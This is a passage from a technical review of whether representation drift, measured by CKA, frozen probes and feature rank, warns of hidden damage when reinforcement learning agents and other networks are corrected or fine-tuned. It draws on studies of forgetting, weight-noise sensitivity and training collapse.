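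A retrained probe can also mislead when it succeeds. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. How well this worked depended much more on the kind of solution each network had than on whether the two computed the same function. Activations that carried a lot of irrelevant input predicted other networks' activations well, even when those networks were trained on a different task. This is another reason to compare a retrained probe with one trained on the raw input.

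### Errors on new data

Training on one dataset does not fully determine how a network responds to other inputs. Braun and colleagues derived which of the perfect solutions to a first task have the least error on a second dataset. Their condition restricts only the product of the weight matrices, W₂W₁, so a network can meet it with almost any activations. In these networks, the activations on the first dataset give no information about the error on the second.

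Suppose a robot arm's network has one hidden unit with activation x₁ + ax₂, and its output equals that activation. The input x₂ measures the tilt of the table, which was zero in every reference state the engineers saved. A correction changes a from 0 to 5. The activations on the reference states don't change, so CKA is 1 and every frozen probe still works. But on a tilted table with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is now 6 instead of 1. No measure of drift can detect this change unless the reference states include a tilted table.

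The theorem rules out any guarantee that the activations and the error are linked. But it covers every solution that exists, and training reaches only some of them, so the two may be linked in practice, as they were for the misleading sentence pairs in the trial by Ding's group.

The expected extra error from random noise in the inputs also depends only on the product W₂W₁. Engineers who worry about a noisy camera can therefore add noise to the images and watch what the agent does. If the network is linear, they would learn nothing more about the effect of the noise by examining the hidden activations.

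### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

Noise in the weights is different, because two networks with identical outputs can respond to it very differently. Braun and colleagues calculated the expected error when every weight receives a small independent random change. For changes with variance σ², their result gives the increase in squared error as

σ²(S‖W₂‖² + mA) + hmSσ⁴

Here S is the average squared length of the inputs, A is the average squared length of the hidden activations, m is the number of outputs and h is the number of hidden units. For a given task and network size, sensitivity varies only with the size of the readout weights, ‖W₂‖², and of the activations, A.

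In the one-unit network, adding noise e₁ and e₂ to the weights changes their product from w₁w₂ to (w₁ + e₁)(w₂ + e₂), a difference of w₂e₁ + w₁e₂ + e₁e₂. The average square of that difference is σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In this example, σ is 0.1 and x is +1 or −1 equally often. A probe, fitted on the network with weights (1, 1) and then frozen, reads the sign of x from the activation.

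| Weights | Activation | CKA with the first network | Frozen probe | Expected squared error under weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 1 | Always right | 0.020 |
| (−1, −1) | −x | 1 | Always wrong | 0.020 |
| (10, 0.1) | 10x | 1 | Always right | 1.000 |

The second network would set off a frozen-probe alarm even though it is exactly as robust as the first. The third is about 50 times more sensitive, but neither the frozen probe nor CKA detects this. CKA ignores overall scale. A probe that estimated the value of x would have detected the tenfold increase, but it would also have raised the alarm for (−1, −1).

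All three networks would also get identical results on every behavioural test, because they compute the same function. An engineer can tell them apart only by inspecting or disturbing their weights and activations. This is a good theoretical reason to look inside a corrected agent, but the quantities to measure are the sizes of its activations and readout weights.

With several units, CKA can change when sensitivity changes, without showing whether sensitivity rose or fell. Suppose a network adds two independent inputs of variance 1, using one hidden unit for each, and every weight it uses is 1. Its expected squared error under the same noise is 0.06. If a correction multiplies the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and divides its readout weight by 10, the output is unchanged, but the error under noise rises to 1.03 and CKA with the original is 0.71. Undoing that correction would make the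 network about 17 times less sensitive, but CKA between the networks before and after would again be 0.71, because the score is the same whichever network comes first.

A fall in CKA can show that a corrected network has become more sensitive to weight noise, but only if the original was among the least sensitive networks that compute the same function. Those networks have the smallest combined activations and readout weights, and they all share one similarity pattern, so a corrected network that computes the same function with a CKA below 1 on the training data cannot be one of them. CKA does not measure how much the sensitivity has increased. Real corrections also change the function somewhere, so this reasoning applies at most to the behaviour they were meant to preserve.

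### Tests on networks with ReLU units

Most practical networks include a non-linear step, and no one has fully described their solution manifolds. Braun and colleagues therefore tested changes that provably preserve the function of networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, starting from eight random initialisations with small weights. They then altered each trained network in four ways and measured its test error as they added noise to the images or the weights. They did not report CKA, but its value on the training images follows from its formula for three of the changes.

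| Change to the trained network | CKA with the original | Effect of noise in the images | Effect of noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all incoming weights by a factor and divide the readout weights by it | 1 | As in the original | Error rises faster |
| Add units with random incoming weights and readout weights of zero | Usually below 1 | As in the original | Error rises faster |
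| Duplicate every unit and halve the readout weights | 1 | As in the original | Error rises faster, but averaging over the copies softens the effect |
| Change incoming weights only along directions in which the training images never vary | 1 | Error rises faster | As in the original |

With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. The added units in the second row have no effect at first, but noise makes their readout weights non-zero, so their random activations reach the output. The fourth change is a realistic version of the tilted table, since the network responds differently only when a pattern absent from its training appears.

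Three of these four changes leave CKA at exactly 1 on the training images while making the network more fragile in some way. The experiment supports the linear theory in a more realistic network, at least for deliberately constructed changes. It doesn't show how often fine-tuning or repair produces similar changes.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers used optimisation to reshape the activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Preserving the classes is a looser condition than preserving the exact outputs. It is also closer to what a behavioural test of a corrected agent checks, since an agent can choose the same actions with somewhat different probabilities.

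### Drift caused by the noise of training

Ordinary training can move a network along its solution manifold. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each update from a few examples, so the weights keep fluctuating after performance has levelled off. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses these fluctuations in a linear network that learned to reproduce its input, one example at a time, with a penalty on large weights.

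Each movement of the weights can be split into two parts. One part leads away from the solution manifold and raises the error, so later updates push the weights back. The other leads along the manifold, where the average error is flat, so nothing corrects the small random steps and they accumulate. This second movement rigidly rotates all the hidden layer's activations around the origin. The rotation changes CKA only slightly, but it makes a frozen probe steadily worse.

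For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution in n dimensions, the rate of drift per training step is

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the penalty. The cube appears because the push along the manifold vanishes on the manifold itself, and exists only while the jitter has carried the weights slightly off it. Halving the learning rate cuts this drift to an eighth. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that an input the network meets often drifts more slowly than the rest, and their simulations closely matched the theory. If the same holds for agents, representations of rarely visited states would drift most during further training, even when nothing is wrong.

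Inputs that a network has learned to ignore can add to the movement. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied four kinds of linear network, two of them trained with rules modelled on biological synapses. In all four, drift was faster when the irrelevant part of the input had more dimensions or varied more. For a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, with relevant inputs of variance 1, the rate is roughly proportional to

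(k − 1)(k + 2 + (n − k)λ/2)

where k is the number of relevant dimensions, n is the total number and λ is the variance of each irrelevant one. With four relevant dimensions, 100 irrelevant ones and λ = 0.1, the second bracket is 11, compared with 6 if the irrelevant inputs were constant. So a busy background could nearly double the drift without affecting the task.

Pashakhanloo found the same tendency in a non-linear network trained to output a position on a ring. Each hidden unit responded to one stretch of the ring, and during continued training the units gradually exchanged stretches. The similarities between the representations of different positions stayed stable, and the network kept performing the task almost perfectly.

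These results give engineers a reason to measure background drift before interpreting drift after a correction. They could train a copy of the original agent as usual for as many updates as the correction used, and measure how far its activations move. They would then need to explain only the corrected agent's drift beyond that amount. A direct weight edit involves no training, so its background drift is zero.

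### Drift and learning in neuroscience

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience, where researchers can record the same neurons in an animal for weeks and find that their responses change while the animal behaves as before. The review *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as a change in the representation of a task with no change in performance on it. If performance also changes, the review calls it learning or forgetting. The definition also excludes fluctuations that later reverse, for example because an animal was briefly more attentive.

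Their definition is narrower than the one used for corrected agents here, which covers any change in activations on the same states. Under the narrower definition, a change in activations after a correction counts as drift if the agent still passes all its tests, and as learning or forgetting if it fails one. This classifies the change by present performance, whereas latent damage concerns only future performance. The definition's exclusion of reversible fluctuations is useful in practice. A single checkpoint may capture a temporary fluctuation in the weights, so engineers can get a steadier measurement by comparing several checkpoints from the end of the correction.

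Drift in this sense need not be a bad sign. Van der Veldt and colleagues suggest that a network drifting among equally good solutions might find one that better withstands changes to its weights. They also describe how a new task might use directions that the old task's representation leaves free, so that the old task needs no protection, or might interfere with the old task, so that continued practice would have to restore performance and would produce a different representation. The evidence on how new learning affects the rate of drift is mixed. Van der Veldt and colleagues read Pashakhanloo's work as a sign that additional tasks could speed up drift in artificial networks, but in one experiment, mice that explored new environments showed slower drift in their representation of a familiar one.

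### From weight noise to later training

The theory connects drift with latent damage only if a network's sensitivity to random weight changes predicts the effects of further training fairly well. That sensitivity also depends on how the noise is scaled. In the one-unit example, every weight received noise of the same size. If the noise is instead 10% of each weight, the networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have an expected squared error of 0.020. Nisioti's group scaled their noise to the size of each layer's weights, so these two networks would appear equally fragile in their test of neighbourhood width.

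Gradient descent brings the difference back, but whether it does harm depends on the learning rate. Suppose further training changes the target from x to 1.1x, which leaves both networks with an error of 0.1. For a loss of half the squared error, one update multiplies a small error by about

1 − η(w₁² + w₂²)

With a learning rate of 0.05, the balanced network's error falls to 0.09, while the unbalanced network overshoots and its error grows to 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.01, the balanced network's error falls only to 0.098, while the unbalanced network reaches the new target almost exactly in a single step. Whether the imbalance makes the network unstable or quick to learn depends on the learning rate, so an engineer would need to know the planned rate before calling the imbalance damage.

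The theorems also concern small linear networks that learn from fixed data. Braun and colleagues describe which solutions exist but not how training might reach them. Pashakhanloo assumes a low learning rate and a network whose learning has already settled, and notes that larger steps can produce more complicated behaviour. A reinforcement learning agent rarely meets these conditions during a correction. Its value network learns from targets that depend on the network's own changing estimates, and the agent visits different states when its policy changes. A small change in the agent's outputs can also grow over an episode as each action leads to a less familiar state, which cannot happen when a network classifies separate images.

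## Agents compared with their earlier selves during further training

Fine-tuning can destroy skills that an agent still needs, because the agent's policy affects which states it trains on. Wołczyk and colleagues tracked the success of simulated robot arms and the activations in the networks controlling them, so their results bear more directly on the claim that representation drift warns of latent damage than results from text and image classifiers do.

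### Forgetting in unvisited states

Wołczyk's group divides the states of a task into two sets. CLOSE states lie near the start of an episode, and the agent visits them constantly. It reaches FAR states only by getting through the CLOSE ones. In a video game, the first level might be CLOSE and every later level FAR. When fine-tuning begins, nearly all the agent's experience comes from CLOSE states. Each update changes weights that the agent also relies on in FAR states, where the agent gathers too little experience to correct the resulting errors.

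This can happen in two ways. An agent with a state coverage gap starts out good in FAR states and poor in CLOSE ones, like the arm that could lift an object out of a drawer but not open the drawer. An agent with an imperfect cloning gap is a slightly flawed copy of a competent one. It would do reasonably well in any state, but its small errors add up, so it seldom reaches the FAR states. Its later moves then get much worse as training improves its early ones.

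The smallest example in the paper is an agent with a single weight, θ, in a world of two states. In the first state, the agent moves to the second with probability θ. In the second, it stays with probability 2|θ − 0.5|. Each step that ends in the second state earns 1, staying in the first earns 0, and returning to the first earns −1. An agent that has trained only in the second state can have θ = 0. It always stays in the second state, as it should, but if it starts in the first, it never leaves.

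Fine-tuning from the first state raises θ, which helps the agent in that state but harms it in the second. Training settles at θ = 0.11, where the chance of staying in the second state has dropped from 1 to 0.78. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is 2.22. At θ = 1 the agent would handle both states perfectly and get a return of 10, but gradient ascent can't reach that value because the return falls past θ = 0.11 before it rises again.

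In a second toy problem, an agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. Its probability of stepping right depends on w·o + b, where the observation o shows which half of the trip it is on. The agent first learned only the walk home. If it had learned this mostly through b, a general tendency to go left, then fine-tuning on the outward trip had to reverse b, and the agent forgot how to walk home. If it had learned through w, which ties its direction to the half of the trip, it forgot much less. In this case, the damage could be predicted from the original weights before fine-tuning started, without measuring drift. Wołczyk and colleagues say that such an analysis is infeasible for deep networks.

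### A robot task in four stages

In the main robot experiment, an arm had to complete four stages in one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The researchers first trained it on the last two stages until it always succeeded. They then fine-tuned it on the whole sequence with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy network and value networks on stored experience. They ran at least 20 copies with different random seeds.

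With no safeguard, success on the two old stages fell to zero while the arm was still learning the new ones. Success on the last stage had fallen to zero after 100,000 training steps. When the arm reached the old stages, it relearned them slowly, and it did no better on the whole task than an arm trained from scratch. Other arms were penalized during training for changing their action probabilities on 10,000 saved examples from the old stages. They completed all four stages in 80% of episodes.

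Further experiments support the explanation that the arm forgot because it was not visiting the old stages. When the researchers put the old stages first in the sequence, the arm did not forget them. When they put more new stages in front, the benefit of pre-training shrank. They measured that benefit as

(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A is a fine-tuned arm's success rate averaged over training and A₀ is the same figure for an arm trained from scratch. A score of 0 means that pre-training was no help, and 1 means perfect success throughout. For the last stage, the score fell from 0.18 with one new stage to about 0 with four, although the first figure is very uncertain. With the penalty, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.98.

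Even small differences between the old and new stages could cause forgetting. In one test, the arm faced the same two tasks twice, and the researchers added a constant to every observation on the first pass. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused complete forgetting.

One example of the imperfect cloning gap comes from NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The original agent had learned by imitating AutoAscend, a rule-based program that plays the game well, but the agent itself rarely left the first level.

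| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Fine-tuned with no safeguard | 647 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC, which discourages changes to important weights | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty for departing from the old policy on states from AutoAscend's games | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty for departing from the old policy on states the agent now visits | 10,588 |

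Plain fine-tuning left the agent slightly worse than one that had never seen the game. The penalties may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers also switched off a bonus for varied actions when they used a safeguard. Still, the best agent scored twice as much as the original, so learning did not have to cause forgetting.

### How the activations moved

To track changes in the robot arm agent's internal representations, Wołczyk and colleagues saved successful trajectories from the pre-trained agent before fine-tuning, along with the activations after every layer. These trajectories came from the skills that fine-tuning put at risk. At several points during fine-tuning, the researchers ran the same trajectories through the current networks and calculated linear CKA between the new and old activations.

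Later layers generally changed more than early ones, though the difference was weaker in the value networks than in the policy network, where it was clear. The policy network's early layers changed rapidly at the start of fine-tuning, then became more like the original again as the arm returned to the old stages. Its later layers did not recover in this way, and neither did the value networks.

The partial return suggests that the arm relearned its old skills in a new way, and so do the action probabilities. The researchers measured how likely the fine-tuned policy was to choose the actions the original policy would have chosen on the last stage. This likelihood rose again as the arm relearned the stage but never regained its original level. An alarm based on the policy network's later layers would have kept sounding while the arm was recovering its skill.

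The permanent change in the value networks is harder to assess because the researchers did not test whether it slowed later training. They also reported CKA only for arms without a safeguard, so the results do not show whether the arms that kept their skills drifted less, as they would have to for drift to be a useful warning sign.

### Whether drift came before the loss of skill

Success on the old stages collapsed early in fine-tuning, and the policy network's early layers also changed early. The researchers did not test which happened first, and they published the CKA results as curves without stating values, so the experiment does not establish how much warning, if any, the drift would give.

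Each stage had its own output layer on top of hidden layers that all the stages shared. While the arm practised only hammering and pushing, it had no data to train the old stages' output layers, so those layers would have stayed fixed, like frozen probes. The arm could then lose its old skills only through changes in the shared hidden layers, so some drift must have come before or with the loss.

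That drift would be a useful warning only if it became noticeable before success fell, and success can fall very quickly. Suppose a task takes 50 actions and a single wrong one ruins it. If the arm gets each action right with probability 0.99, it succeeds 61% of the time. At 0.95 it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 0.90 almost never. The arm in the experiment showed a similar pattern. After 100,000 training steps it still gave high probability to some of the correct actions on the last stage, but its success rate was already zero. The probabilities collapsed across all the saved trajectories only after 500,000 training steps. A gradual measure such as CKA could likewise show only moderate drift when the skill is already gone.

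Engineers can also detect this kind of forgetting without looking inside the network, by starting episodes in FAR states. Wołczyk and colleagues did this in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player moves through a sequence of rooms. They pre-trained an agent from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it from the first room. For about 20 million steps, agents with and without a safeguard performed alike because neither had reached Room 7. Starting both agents in Room 7 showed that the unprotected one was losing its ability there. It began to improve once it reached the room by itself, but it never matched the original agent.

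In the NetHack test, AutoAscend played until it entered a chosen level, and the agents then continued from that position. The test used 200 saved games for each level. How early drift warns of damage therefore depends on the test used to measure that damage. Drift might appear long before ordinary return falls, but give no advance warning of a lower score on a test that starts where the agent has lost skill.

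To save reference states for CKA, engineers have to know which situations matter, much as they would to design a test of the agent's behavior. If they have a simulator, they may as well run the agent in those situations and see whether it succeeds. Measuring drift has a clearer advantage for a physical robot, because engineers can pass recorded states through its network without recreating the situations.

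### Changes in action probabilities as a rival predictor

Drift also has to compete with a measure of how far the agent's outputs have changed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. The best they found was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. For an agent, it is the average over states s of

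Σₐ π₀(a|s) log( π₀(a|s) / π(a|s) )

where π₀(a|s) is the original policy's probability of action a and π(a|s) is the new policy's. If the two policies agree in every state, the divergence is 0. If the original chose equally between two grasps and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.51. For a language model, the possible answers take the place of actions.

Computing the KL divergence requires no hidden activations or data from the old tasks, so it belongs among the behavioural measurements B that drift has to outperform. It also detects changes that don't affect return, because two policies can earn the same reward while choosing very different actions.

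Shenfeld and colleagues made their most detailed comparison with a small image network. They trained it to recognise items of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For the second task the network output a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so there were many equally good ways to answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the network on the digits alone, some by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. They measured how much worse the copies became at recognising clothing. Including checkpoints saved during training, they had about 500 results per method.

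The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounted for.

| What the researchers compared before and after fine-tuning | R² |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities, by KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Output probabilities, by KL divergence with the two models exchanged | 0.93 |
| Output probabilities, by total variation, a measure based on absolute differences | 0.80 |
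| Weights, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Hidden activations, by two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |

Activation change gave some indication of forgetting, but much less than the KL divergence did. The relation also differed between training methods, so the same amount of drift went with different amounts of damage. An engineer could not safely use a drift alarm calibrated on one correction method for another. The researchers measured activation change as a simple distance, and CKA might have done better or worse.

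Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the role of KL divergence by controlling it. For each digit image, they found the probabilities over the correct answers that were closest to the original network's outputs, and drew training answers from them. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the link between divergence and forgetting is unlikely to be a side effect of the training method. However, they say they cannot yet explain why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old abilities.

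The relation was weaker in language models, where R² was 0.71. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them as it improved performance on the new task. A robot model also kept more of its skill with drawers when it learned to pick up a can through reinforcement learning.

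For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues used a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. They applied it to random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning to about the same accuracy on the new task.

Drift on unrelated text distinguished the training method that had damaged old abilities from the one that had not, which accuracy on the new task could not do. This is encouraging for the claim that drift can warn of damage. But the comparison involves only two training methods, so any quantity that differed between them would have passed the same test. It also does not show whether adding drift would improve a forecast based on the KL divergence.

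Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own attempts. Suppose a robot arm chooses three grasps with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last two work on a new object. If reinforcement learning rewards success and preserves the ratio between the two working grasps, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning might instead use examples that always show the third grasp, which moves the policy much further from its starting point. They prove that reinforcement learning finds the successful policy closest to the original under simplifying assumptions, which neural networks may not satisfy.

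### Where the two studies conflict

The agents that Wołczyk and colleagues trained forgot even though they learned by reinforcement. Some used soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience that may come from older versions of the policy, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not study algorithms of this kind. But the Montezuma's Revenge agent also forgot, and it used PPO, which trains on the agent's current attempts. The two groups' results may differ because their learners started with different abilities. A language model that already solves some of the new problems can improve by making those answers more likely, while a robotic arm that has never hammered in a nail has to change its behaviour much more.

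The best safeguard in NetHack was a penalty on the same KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used as a predictor, applied to the states the agent was visiting. Its success fits their account. The penalty failed completely on the robot task and in Montezuma's Revenge because it also held the agent to its old behaviour in CLOSE states, where it needed to learn something new.

NetHack also shows that a policy can stay close to the original on the states it currently visits and still lose a skill it needs elsewhere. Some games include Sokoban levels, where the player pushes boxes to solve puzzles and gains equipment that helps much later. The agent penalised for divergence on current states struggled to retain this skill because it met no Sokoban levels early in fine-tuning. The agent with a penalty on states from AutoAscend's games kept practising the right moves and retained the skill.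 Representation drift on reference states saved from Sokoban levels might reveal the loss, but so would the KL divergence on the same states.

### Large drift in transformers that learned to control robots

Low CKA did not separate success from failure in Takagi's (2022) study of transformers, *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*. Takagi compared three decision transformers, which treat control as predicting the next action in a recorded sequence of returns, states and actions. One had first trained on text, another on images, and the third started from random weights. Takagi fine-tuned all three on recordings of simulated robots and compared each layer's activations before and after.

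CKA gave little indication of which of the three models worked on Hopper, a one-legged robot. It was low in almost every layer of both pre-trained models, but the text model scored 79.5 and the image model scored 2.6, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. The model that started from random weights tended to have higher CKA values than either pre-trained model, and it scored 67.7.

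Both pre-trained models changed little in their weights but a great deal in their activations. Takagi suggests that changes in the early layers can spread through the connections that carry signals past later layers. If so, a small change in weights can produce large drift in activations.

The text model also seems to have retained something useful. When Takagi trained the models using only the current time step, the text model scored 83.7 on Hopper and the randomly initialised one scored −0.24. Over the first four rounds of that training, the text model's attention reached about as far back in the sequence as before, except in one block of layers. Transplanting any single block from the text model, except that one, into the randomly initialised network made the network learn faster. CKA on the activations could easily miss this kind of continuity.

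The CKA analysis used the debiased formula, but only 100 samples and one random seed. More importantly, the original models had never controlled a robot, so they had no control skills for fine-tuning to destroy. The study shows that large drift can accompany good or bad learning, but it can't show how often a corrected agent with large drift is damaged.

### What correlation over a training run can show

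Suppose an engineer saves 50 checkpoints while fine-tuning a robot arm. CKA similarity to the original agent falls steadily from 1 to 0.5, and success on an old skill falls steadily from 100% to zero. CKA and success would be almost perfectly correlated, but success would be correlated just as strongly with anything else that changed steadily, such as the number of training steps or the distance the weights had moved. Because the 50 checkpoints come from one agent with one training history, they are much weaker evidence than 50 separate agents would be.

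With closely spaced checkpoints, a single run can show whether drift became noticeable before the skill began to fail. It can also disprove a general rule, as happened when the robot arm agent relearned its old stages while its later layers stayed different. But to find out whether drift predicts damage, researchers need to compare many runs after the same amount of training, so that training time doesn't explain why some agents drifted more than others.

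Showing that drift in a particular layer caused the damage requires an intervention. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) intervened on vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. Their experiments show how differently networks can depend on their layers, although they don't measure drift from an earlier version, because they were done inside policies that had already been fine-tuned. Setting the activations of any one layer to zero reduced X-VLA's success rate on one group of tasks from 98.8% to zero. In SmolVLA, zeroing one layer of the part that generates actions reduced average success only from 74.8% to 71.0%. The same amount of drift in one layer could therefore disable one agent and barely affect another.

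Grant and colleagues also recorded a model's activations while a robot did one task and inserted them into the same model while it attempted another. By their main measure, this made the robot follow the first task's path in 99.6% of cases with π₀.₅ and 52.1% with SmolVLA. In π₀.₅, random changes of the same size had no more effect than chance. On a physical arm, the inserted activations produced the wrong task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The arm never did the wrong task without them.

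The probes identified the type of instruction from each model's activations with over 99% accuracy, even on tasks where the policy hardly used that information. One model, for example, still succeeded in 96% of trials on some tasks when it received no instruction.

Engineers could apply the same technique to an agent that had lost a skill during a correction. They would run the corrected agent in the old situations and replace one layer's activations with those the original agent produces for the same states. If the skill came back, they would have good evidence that changes up to that layer had caused the loss. They would still need separate evidence that drift had become noticeable before the skill failed.

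## Falling feature rank as a warning of collapse

Some agents lose the ability to perform a task while still training on it, even though the task hasn't changed. Several research groups have recorded the activations inside such agents' networks during this decline. These recordings can show whether an internal change is noticeable before performance falls. Much of this research tracks feature rank, the number of directions needed to capture nearly all the variance of the last hidden layer's activations. When the rank is very low, the network can respond to different states in only a few distinct ways.

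### Feature rank, dead units and capacity loss

To compute feature rank, an engineer tabulates the last hidden layer's activations, also called its features, as she would for CKA. A standard calculation splits the table into independent directions and gives each one's share of the variance. She sorts the shares from largest to smallest and counts how many it takes to pass 99%. If the shares are 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%, two directions cover 98% and three cover 99.5%, so the rank is 3. In general, it is the smallest k for which

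(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_D²) > 0.99

where σ₁ to σ_D are the table's singular values in descending order and D is the number of units. This definition omits the centring step in CKA, so a unit's constant level of activation counts as variance too.

Feature rank describes a single checkpoint, so an engineer can compute it even if nobody saved the original agent. To measure drift, she would compare the ranks of the original and corrected agents on the same reference states. Rotating all of a layer's features doesn't change its rank. Like CKA, rank can also miss the loss of a weak but essential signal. If a correction erased the direction with 0.5% of the variance, the rank would still be 3.

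Researchers use several versions of the formula. Kumar and colleagues (2021), whose work drew attention to rank in reinforcement learning, added up the singular values without squaring them, which gives a rank of 4 in the same example. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, counted the directions above a fixed size. That count falls to zero if all the features shrink towards zero, but a version based on shares does not change. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, compared five versions during training and found average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99. An engineer therefore can't apply one paper's safe threshold to another paper's formula.

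Rank often falls because units die. A ReLU unit is dead if its output is zero for every state in the sample, and a ReLU layer's rank cannot exceed its number of live units. For tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, Moalla and colleagues instead looked for outputs that barely varied, with a standard deviation below 0.001.

Before applying its non-linear step, a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation. A ReLU unit turns any negative pre-activation into 0, whether it is −2 or −200. The pre-activation norm, which measures the overall size of these sums across a layer, can therefore grow much larger while the features stay the same size.

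Unlike these quantities, the capacity-loss test measures plasticity directly. It trains a copy of a checkpoint on a new target for a fixed number of steps and records the remaining error. The target is usually the output of another network with random weights, which is unrelated to the agent's task. If the original agent ends with an error of 0.02 and the corrected one with 0.08, the correction has reduced plasticity, at least for targets of that kind.

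Lyle and colleagues give an example of a difference that such a test can find but that isn't visible in behaviour. A network whose output weights are all zero and a network whose ReLU units are all stuck at zero both output zero for every input, but the first adapts to new targets much more easily.

### Early results in value networks

Kumar's group studied value networks that learned from fixed datasets. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the networks' feature rank collapsed in a significant fraction of Atari video games, and that performance fell with it. Kumar's group attributed the collapse partly to bootstrapping, in which a value network learns from targets built on its own estimates. The group's mathematical analysis assumed linear networks and infinitesimal learning rates.

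Lyle and colleagues saved checkpoints from three types of value-based agent as they learned to play Atari games. They then trained each checkpoint for 50,000 steps to match the outputs of a random network and measured the remaining error. In most games, later checkpoints did modestly worse than earlier ones. This may be partly because such agents have to fit a long series of changing targets. When the researchers trained small networks on 30 random targets in succession, using 1,000 images of digits, the networks became steadily worse at fitting new targets, but networks with about a million weights improved.

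Feature rank fell consistently only in games where rewards were rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Capacity loss also rose in games with frequent rewards, and an engineer watching only rank would have missed that loss of plasticity.

Lyle and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently high feature rank appears necessary for progress but does not guarantee it, because an agent can fail for many other reasons, such as poor exploration. In games where the Rainbow agent failed to reach human level, it mostly ended below half the average human score when its feature rank was low, and tended to do better when its rank was high. One agent learned a version of Pong only after its collapsed rank had recovered.

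They also tried to prevent the collapse by adding extra outputs to the network and penalising it when those outputs moved away from multiples of their initial values. This tended to raise feature rank and greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but it slowed learning in games such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the disadvantage, which suggests that the penalty had been using up capacity the agent needed.

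### How agents trained with PPO collapsed

Moalla and colleagues extended this work to policy networks. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that collects a batch of experience with the current policy and makes several passes over it to update the policy and value networks. Each extra pass fits the networks more closely to experience that will soon be out of date. The researchers could therefore speed up any deterioration by adding passes, without changing the task.

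They trained agents on six Atari games and on four simulated robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: Ant, Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper. They ran each robot task with tanh units and again with ReLU units, making eight robot configurations. For each game and robot configuration, they tried three different numbers of passes, with five random seeds each.

| Observation | Atari games | Simulated robots |
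|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation norm of the policy network grew | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 configurations |
| Feature rank of the policy network declined | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 configurations |
| Performance collapsed | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 robots |

In the Atari agents that collapsed, nearly every unit in the policy network's last hidden layer had died. The network's output then depended only on its constant bias terms, so the agent chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Capacity loss rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed, and further training could no longer improve the policy.

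More passes made the pre-activation norm grow faster and the rank fall sooner. Fewer passes only delayed the collapse. On the game Phoenix, agents with the standard four passes also collapsed when Moalla and colleagues trained them twice as long. They reproduced the collapse with separate, widely used code to rule out a bug in their own.

### Which signal came first

The pre-activation norm gave the earliest sign, growing steadily from well before any collapse. But it grew in every game and every robot configuration, including those in which performance never collapsed, so an alarm triggered by any growth would have gone off for every agent. The speed of growth might be more informative, since faster growth went with earlier collapse, but Moalla and colleagues did not set a threshold or measure how far in advance it would have warned of collapse.

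A gradual decline in rank came later and was more selective. It occurred in five Atari games, and performance collapsed in three of them. The agents in the other two might have collapsed with more training, or they may have settled safely at a lower rank. The final fall to a rank near zero was a reliable sign of failure, but it coincided with the collapse in performance, so it gave no useful warning.

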